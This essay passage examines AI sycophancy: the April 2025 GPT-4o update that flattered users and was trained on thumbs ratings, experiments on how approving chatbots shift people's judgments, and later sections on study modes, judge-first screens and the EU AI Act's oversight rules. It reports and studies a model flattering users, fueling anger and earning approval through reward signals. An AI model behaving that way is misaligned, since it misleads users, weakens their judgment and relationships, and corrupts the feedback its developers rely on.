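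### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too much. The new version also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

Users' ratings had influenced the update twice, first in training and then in testing. In training, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with a set of *reward signals*, and the training process makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things like whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting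 sycophancy.

Each of those changes had looked beneficial on its own. The example of ten shipped changes omits this danger because it adds up their effects as if they didn't interact.

The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. It went with the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

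The A/B test was a poor check on the model because OpenAI had just trained it partly to earn approval, and a model trained that way will tend to do well on a test of whether people like it.

Users also helped to expose the problem. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday had concluded that the update wasn't behaving as intended. It doesn't explain why feedback after the release was more useful than feedback in the A/B test, but many more people were using the new version by then, and a written complaint or a screenshot of an absurd compliment gives much more information than a thumbs-down. OpenAI also publishes no figures from the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update or how much the thumbs signal contributed.

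OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and treat problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction."

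### Experiments on flattering assistants

Flattery is more than a matter of style for a company if it affects people's judgment. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The table gives the estimated effect of approving replies compared with disapproving ones, on seven-point scales.

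| | Imagined dispute, varying tone | Imagined dispute, varying source | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these effects were significant. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologized or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. The letters are better evidence than the scales because participants had to write something.

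A warm, humanlike tone didn't significantly change the effect on people's judgment, and neither did telling them that a person had written the reply. They trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them about as much. Labeling advice as AI-generated therefore seems unlikely to solve the problem.

Ordinary chatbots also often take people's side. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 AI models 2,000 forum posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, so the rate may be quite different for current models.

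The main weakness of the experiments is that they had no neutral reply for comparison. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), gives the instructions for the live chat. Regardless of whether the user had done anything wrong, one chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as the opposite.

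Participants who had behaved well but got the disapproving chatbot had good reason to rate it low. Disapproval may also have made some people too ready to apologize, in which case flattery caused only part of the difference. The researchers explain that a neutral comparison is hard to build because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The objection to disapproving replies applies less to the imagined disputes, where those replies agreed with the forum's verdict.

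PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which people discussed political topics such as gun control with a chatbot that agreed with them or one that questioned their views, while a control chatbot talked about owning dogs and cats. It reports that flattery raised people's opinion of themselves relative to others.

The penalty for disagreeing was modest. The published percentages imply that people in the live chat rated the disapproving chatbot's quality at about 5 out of 7, even after it had told them they were wrong for eight rounds. Their intentions to return may not predict what they would do, since early intentions predicted later use only weakly in the 1989 study by Davis and colleagues.

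But a company that A/B tests two versions and ships whichever one scores higher will choose flattery however small the gap is. These experiments suggest that $r$ is negative for changes that make a chatbot more approving in personal disputes, but they don't show that it is negative for most product changes.

### Why companies use these metrics, and what they could add

Companies have good reasons to collect ratings. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. People who ask for working code or a recipe soon find out whether the answer was any good, and a company that ignored their complaints would leave a lot of mistakes in place. Companies can also collect ratings when there is no correct answer to check against, which is the case for much of what people ask a chatbot. Analysts can't score advice about a quarrel the way they would score a diagnosis, but they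 can count how many users liked it.

This supports using ratings more than it supports relying on them alone. Where an answer key exists, a company could also require that accuracy not fall. In the invented example with $r$ at −0.3, this requirement turns a loss of 2.4 points into a gain of 2.8, although the company ships only four of its 20 changes. But analysts need about 25,000 scored decisions with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point drop in accuracy from 80%.

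Small losses are even harder to find one at a time. A change that lowers accuracy by 0.24 points takes about 440,000 scored decisions per version to detect. But a company can look for the combined effect of ten such changes by keeping a random group of users on last year's version and comparing them with everyone else. Detecting a combined loss of 2.4 points takes only about 4,400 decisions per group. The comparison would also pick up harmful interactions between changes, of the kind OpenAI described. The drawback is that some users spend a year without improvements they would have liked.

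OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily, which should help when people eventually find out how things went. A student who resented a chatbot's questions in October may be glad of them after her exam in December. Asking her in December also gives more weight to her considered preferences, in the terms of the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. But a man who never learns that a chatbot's flattery led him to lose a friend may be just as satisfied with the chatbot a year later.

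### Optional study modes

Some companies offer study modes, in which a chatbot gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying answers. Users choose the mode, so it doesn't have to win an A/B test among people who only wanted an answer.

Few people may choose a study mode, however. In the trading game by Zhu and colleagues, the Coach, which commented on players' own moves, was far less popular than the Advisor, which recommended moves. A student who turns on a study mode in the afternoon can also turn it off when she is stuck at midnight, which is when her impulses and considered preferences are most likely to differ.

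Usage figures can't show whether a study mode works. The students who turn it on are probably more motivated than those who don't, so they would tend to do better on exams even if it taught them nothing.

A company could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which students to invite to use the mode, then testing everyone without AI a few months later. Suppose 30% of the invited students use it and 10% of the others do, and the invited group scores one point higher on average. The invitation changed the behavior of 20% of students, so the mode raised those students' scores by about five points. This calculation fails if the invitation also affects scores in another way, such as by reminding students to study.

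The test also needs a large sample because most students ignore the invitation. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the company would need about 3,500 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that one-point difference. A popular chatbot has more than enough student users, but the company would have to get schools to share exam results or persuade students to take a test that doesn't improve the company's metrics.

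## Who may require a user to make the effort

A student can turn off a study mode when she is stuck, but a hospital can require its radiologists to use a screen that makes them judge each case before seeing the aid's advice. Suppose a long trial showed that the screen leads to two more correct decisions in every hundred but adds 30 seconds per case, and that most radiologists still dislike it after six months. People who go by measured results would probably keep it. People who also count users' ratings would ask whether the gain justifies the burden, and people who favor better design would first try the screen only on doubtful cases. All of them could accept the trial's results and still disagree about whether the hospital may require the screen.

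### When the user bears the error

Anti-paternalists argue that a competent adult may trade accuracy for ease in her own affairs. Someone choosing a phone plan might accept an AI's recommendation, even though she knows she will sometimes pay a few dollars too much, because she would rather spend her evening on something else. A designer who makes her compare the plans first replaces her judgment of what her time is worth with his own.

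This argument assumes she knows what she is giving up. John Stuart Mill, who defended a version of it in *On Liberty* (1859), made an exception for ignorance. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passerby may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the passerby should warn him and let him decide.

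A user who wrongly believes that two screens are equally accurate hasn't chosen ease over accuracy either. But a designer nearly always has time to tell her how much accuracy and how much work judging first would add. If she believes him and still says no, he can overrule her only by claiming to know better than she does what her time is worth, and an accuracy trial can't show that he does.

Warnings sometimes fail, as they did with the planners who kept believing in what-if analysis. With such users, a designer might reasonably go further, for example by requiring a trial month with separate scores for each screen. That justification no longer applies once the user accepts the scores and still declines the aid.

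It also matters who imposes the step. A company that sells only a judge-first app hardly restricts people who can install a different one, but a law requiring the step in every app would restrict them. An employer pays for a radiologist's time and may tell her how to do her job, as it does with checklists. It has less right to demand practice she doesn't need for the job, or to expect her to read as many cases a day after it has made each one take longer.

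### When a user wants to be slowed down

The same adult may want the extra step when she thinks about it calmly, even if she resents it late in the day with ten cases left. This is the same conflict between impulses and considered preferences as in the model of the media feed. People sometimes handle it with a *commitment device*, an arrangement that makes it harder to change their minds later.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) discuss a well-known example, Thaler and Benartzi's Save More Tomorrow program. Employees agree now to put more into their pensions each time they get a raise. Agreeing is easy because it doesn't reduce their current pay, and inertia keeps most people from leaving once the increases begin.

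A chatbot could offer something similar. A student could ask it to help only after she has tried a problem herself, and choose a setting that delays cancellation until the next morning, so that she can still opt out but not at the moment she is stuck.

This justifies holding people to a choice they made, but not making the choice for them. A designer who thinks users would want to be slowed down can let them try both versions, show them their results, and then offer to lock them into the slower one. If few accept, the designer has probably mistaken his own preferences for theirs. A low opt-out rate wouldn't tell him much, because inertia also keeps people in arrangements they never wanted.

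The calm choice isn't always the wiser one. On Sunday, the student may underestimate how tired she will be on Wednesday. A lock that expires after a week would limit the harm from a bad plan.

### When someone else bears the error

A wrong diagnosis harms the patient and a wrong risk score harms the defendant, so how much the professional likes the decision aid should have little weight. This applies to many uses that EU law treats as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in surgery. The user is an examiner, recruiter, lender or surgeon, and most of the harm from a mistake falls on someone else.

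The anti-paternalist has no good reply, since the right to accept errors in one's own affairs doesn't extend to other people's. But the argument supports whichever design does the least harm, which may not be the one that requires more effort. If judging first makes radiologists reject too much good advice, patients should want the AI-first screen, even if the radiologists would rather judge first.

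The professional's experience still affects patients. If the screen is slow or she resents it, she may see fewer patients or give careless first answers. Her displeasure also matters in itself, though very little compared with a missed tumor.

A defendant may want more than accuracy. Suppose a judge who forms her own judgment before seeing the risk score makes the same decisions as she would otherwise, but reads each file before she sees the score. People would disagree about whether she owes the defendant this, and a larger trial wouldn't settle it. Some would say she does, because he is entitled to have a person consider his case. Others would say it does him no good if the outcome is the same.

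### Nudges, boosts and judge-first screens

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff distinguish two ways to influence decisions without bans or payments. A *nudge* steers people's behavior by changing the setting of a choice, for example by enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. By Thaler and Sunstein's definition, it must be "easy and cheap to avoid." A *boost* improves people's ability to make their own decisions. It needs their cooperation, so they have to know its purpose and be free to decline.

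One boost teaches people to turn percentages into counts. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 80% of cases but gives false alarms to 10% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, 8 of the 10 who are ill test positive, along with 99 of the 990 who are healthy, so only about 7% of positive results are correct. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught people to make this conversion and found no drop in performance after 15 weeks.

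A compulsory judge-first screen is neither a nudge nor a boost, because the user can't avoid or decline it. If the step is on by default but easy to turn off, it is a nudge, though an unusual one because it prompts people to think, whereas typical defaults work because people don't think about them. An opt-in version could be a boost if it improves the user's own judgment.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest telling nudges from boosts by removing the intervention. If people go back to their old behavior, it was probably a nudge, and if the change lasts, it was more likely a boost. With a decision aid, researchers could switch users to an AI-first screen to see whether they still catch the AI's mistakes, or take the AI away and test them alone. For experienced radiologists, they would also need a comparison group that had used an AI-first screen all along, because judging first might have helped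 by keeping their skills from declining.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff warn that nudges might violate autonomy and transparency. A screen that openly asks for an answer is transparent, so the objection to a compulsory one is that it forces users, not that it manipulates them. Transparency is a bigger problem when software gives some users a more demanding screen because of their personality or past behavior. Those users should at least know why their screen is different.

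### Compulsory, default and opt-in versions

People who enjoy effortful thinking seem most likely to choose an extra step. The table uses invented numbers to show what this could mean for 1,000 users, half of whom enjoy such thinking. In this example, judging first adds 2 points to the accuracy of anyone who does it.

| | Opt-in | On by default | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who enjoy thinking and get the step | 150 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
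| Other users who get the step | 50 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Average gain, users who enjoy thinking | 0.6 points | 1.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Average gain, other users | 0.2 points | 1.2 points | 2.0 points |

The opt-in version reaches one user in five, and three-quarters of those users enjoy thinking. The default version helps both groups far more but leaves the same 0.4-point gap between them. The compulsory version closes the gap only if everyone does the work. If the 300 people who would have turned the step off enter any answer just to see the AI's, the compulsory version annoys them and produces the same gains as the default.

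Automatic enrollment in pension plans has a similar weakness. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff cite evidence that it gets more people into a plan without necessarily raising their contribution rates.

The assumption about who opts in could also be wrong. In the 2021 meal experiment, forcing lowered trust and preference only among people who scored high on need for cognition. If they also avoided an opt-in version, it would mostly reach people who scored lower. Participants couldn't choose a screen, so their ratings only hint at who would opt in.

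When users' mistakes harm only themselves, the best compromise seems to be turning the aid on by default, with a clear way to turn it off. This reaches people who would never have looked for the setting and lets others refuse. The case for requiring the aid is stronger when mistakes harm someone else. But a hospital would first have to show that the aid reduces harmful mistakes among people who would otherwise turn it off, since they are the only users a requirement would add.

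### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a company that provides such a system must enable the people overseeing it to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much (*automation bias*) and to disregard or reverse its output.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They question whether it should require only awareness of automation bias when it could regulate the risk directly. Awareness may have little effect, since training medical students to counter their biases did not significantly reduce their diagnostic errors in a 2014 trial by Sherbino and colleagues.

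Article 14 doesn't require a judge-first step, but it allows one. Oversight measures must be in proportion to the risk, and the provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organization that uses it.

The article does impose an extra step on remote biometric identification, such as finding a person by matching a face against a database. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose two checkers judge independently, and each confirms half of the false matches and 90% of the true ones. Together they would confirm 25% of the false matches and 81% of the true ones, so this step also reduces false matches at the expense of missing more true ones. The second check helps less if both people rely on the same AI output. Law enforcement, border control, migration and asylum uses are exempt where the step is deemed disproportionate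 under EU or national law, although a false match in these areas can do great harm.

These rules don't apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirements for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The list includes recruitment, credit and the administration of justice. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply regardless. Article 14 might therefore never apply to an older AI-first tool that a private clinic keeps using.

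Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), has published a nonbinding guide to Article 14. It recommends countering automation bias with training and a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately gives some wrong answers. For example, the system might propose the wrong insulin dose to test whether the doctor notices. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because the deliberate errors could lead to real ones. It doesn't ask for judge-first steps. In its example of ordinary use, the system proposes a dose first, and the doctor then approves or adjusts it.

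Planted errors are a reasonable way to test whether doctors catch mistakes, but doctors may be more alert in a test than on a busy ward. A doctor who distrusts every suggestion would also do well on this test, so hospitals should also count how many correct doses she changes.

The European Commission is also preparing guidelines on high-risk AI, but the stated purpose of its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) is to help decide which systems count as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that under the drafts, human involvement doesn't take a system out of that category.

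Technical standards could matter more. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that providers who follow the official standards will be presumed to comply with the Act. AESIA lists a European standard on human oversight that is still in development. If the final version included a judge-first step, many companies would probably adopt that step to be safe. Laux and Ruschemeier want standards to refer to current research on automation bias, and that research doesn't yet justify requiring the step in every case.

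A first judgment could still be useful as evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is hard to prove, partly because nobody may know what the unbiased decision would have been. AESIA recommends recording both the system's proposal and the person's final decision, but those records don't show whether the person changed her mind. An organization could keep the added effort small by asking for a first judgment in a random 5% of cases, then check how often people switch to the AI's answer. This wouldn't prove that switching was a mistake, but it would show how much the AI influences decisions.

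### Which disagreements evidence could settle

More data would end some of the dispute over imposing a disliked design, but each argument also depends on a judgment about values.

| | What evidence could show | What would remain a question of values |
|---|---|---|
| The user bears the error | Whether users still decline after seeing their own results with each version | Whether an informed refusal is final |
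| The user may want to be slowed down | Whether people who have tried both versions choose a lock | Which of a person's conflicting wishes should count |
| Someone else bears the error | Whether the design prevents serious mistakes, and how many people wait longer | How much of a professional's effort a prevented mistake is worth |
| Some people won't opt in | Who opts in, and whether people who have no choice do the thinking | Whether to give up some freedom of choice to narrow a gap |

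Some disputes that look like conflicts of values may disappear once people have the facts. If nearly all radiologists chose the judge-first screen after seeing their own results, the hospital would have little need to require it. If the screen turned out to prevent only trivial mistakes, few people would want the hospital to require it.

Most people would think the screen in the hospital's trial is worth the extra time if it leads to more correct decisions about tumors. They may still disagree about whether the radiologist should work later, the hospital should pay for the extra time, or the next patient should have a shorter appointment.
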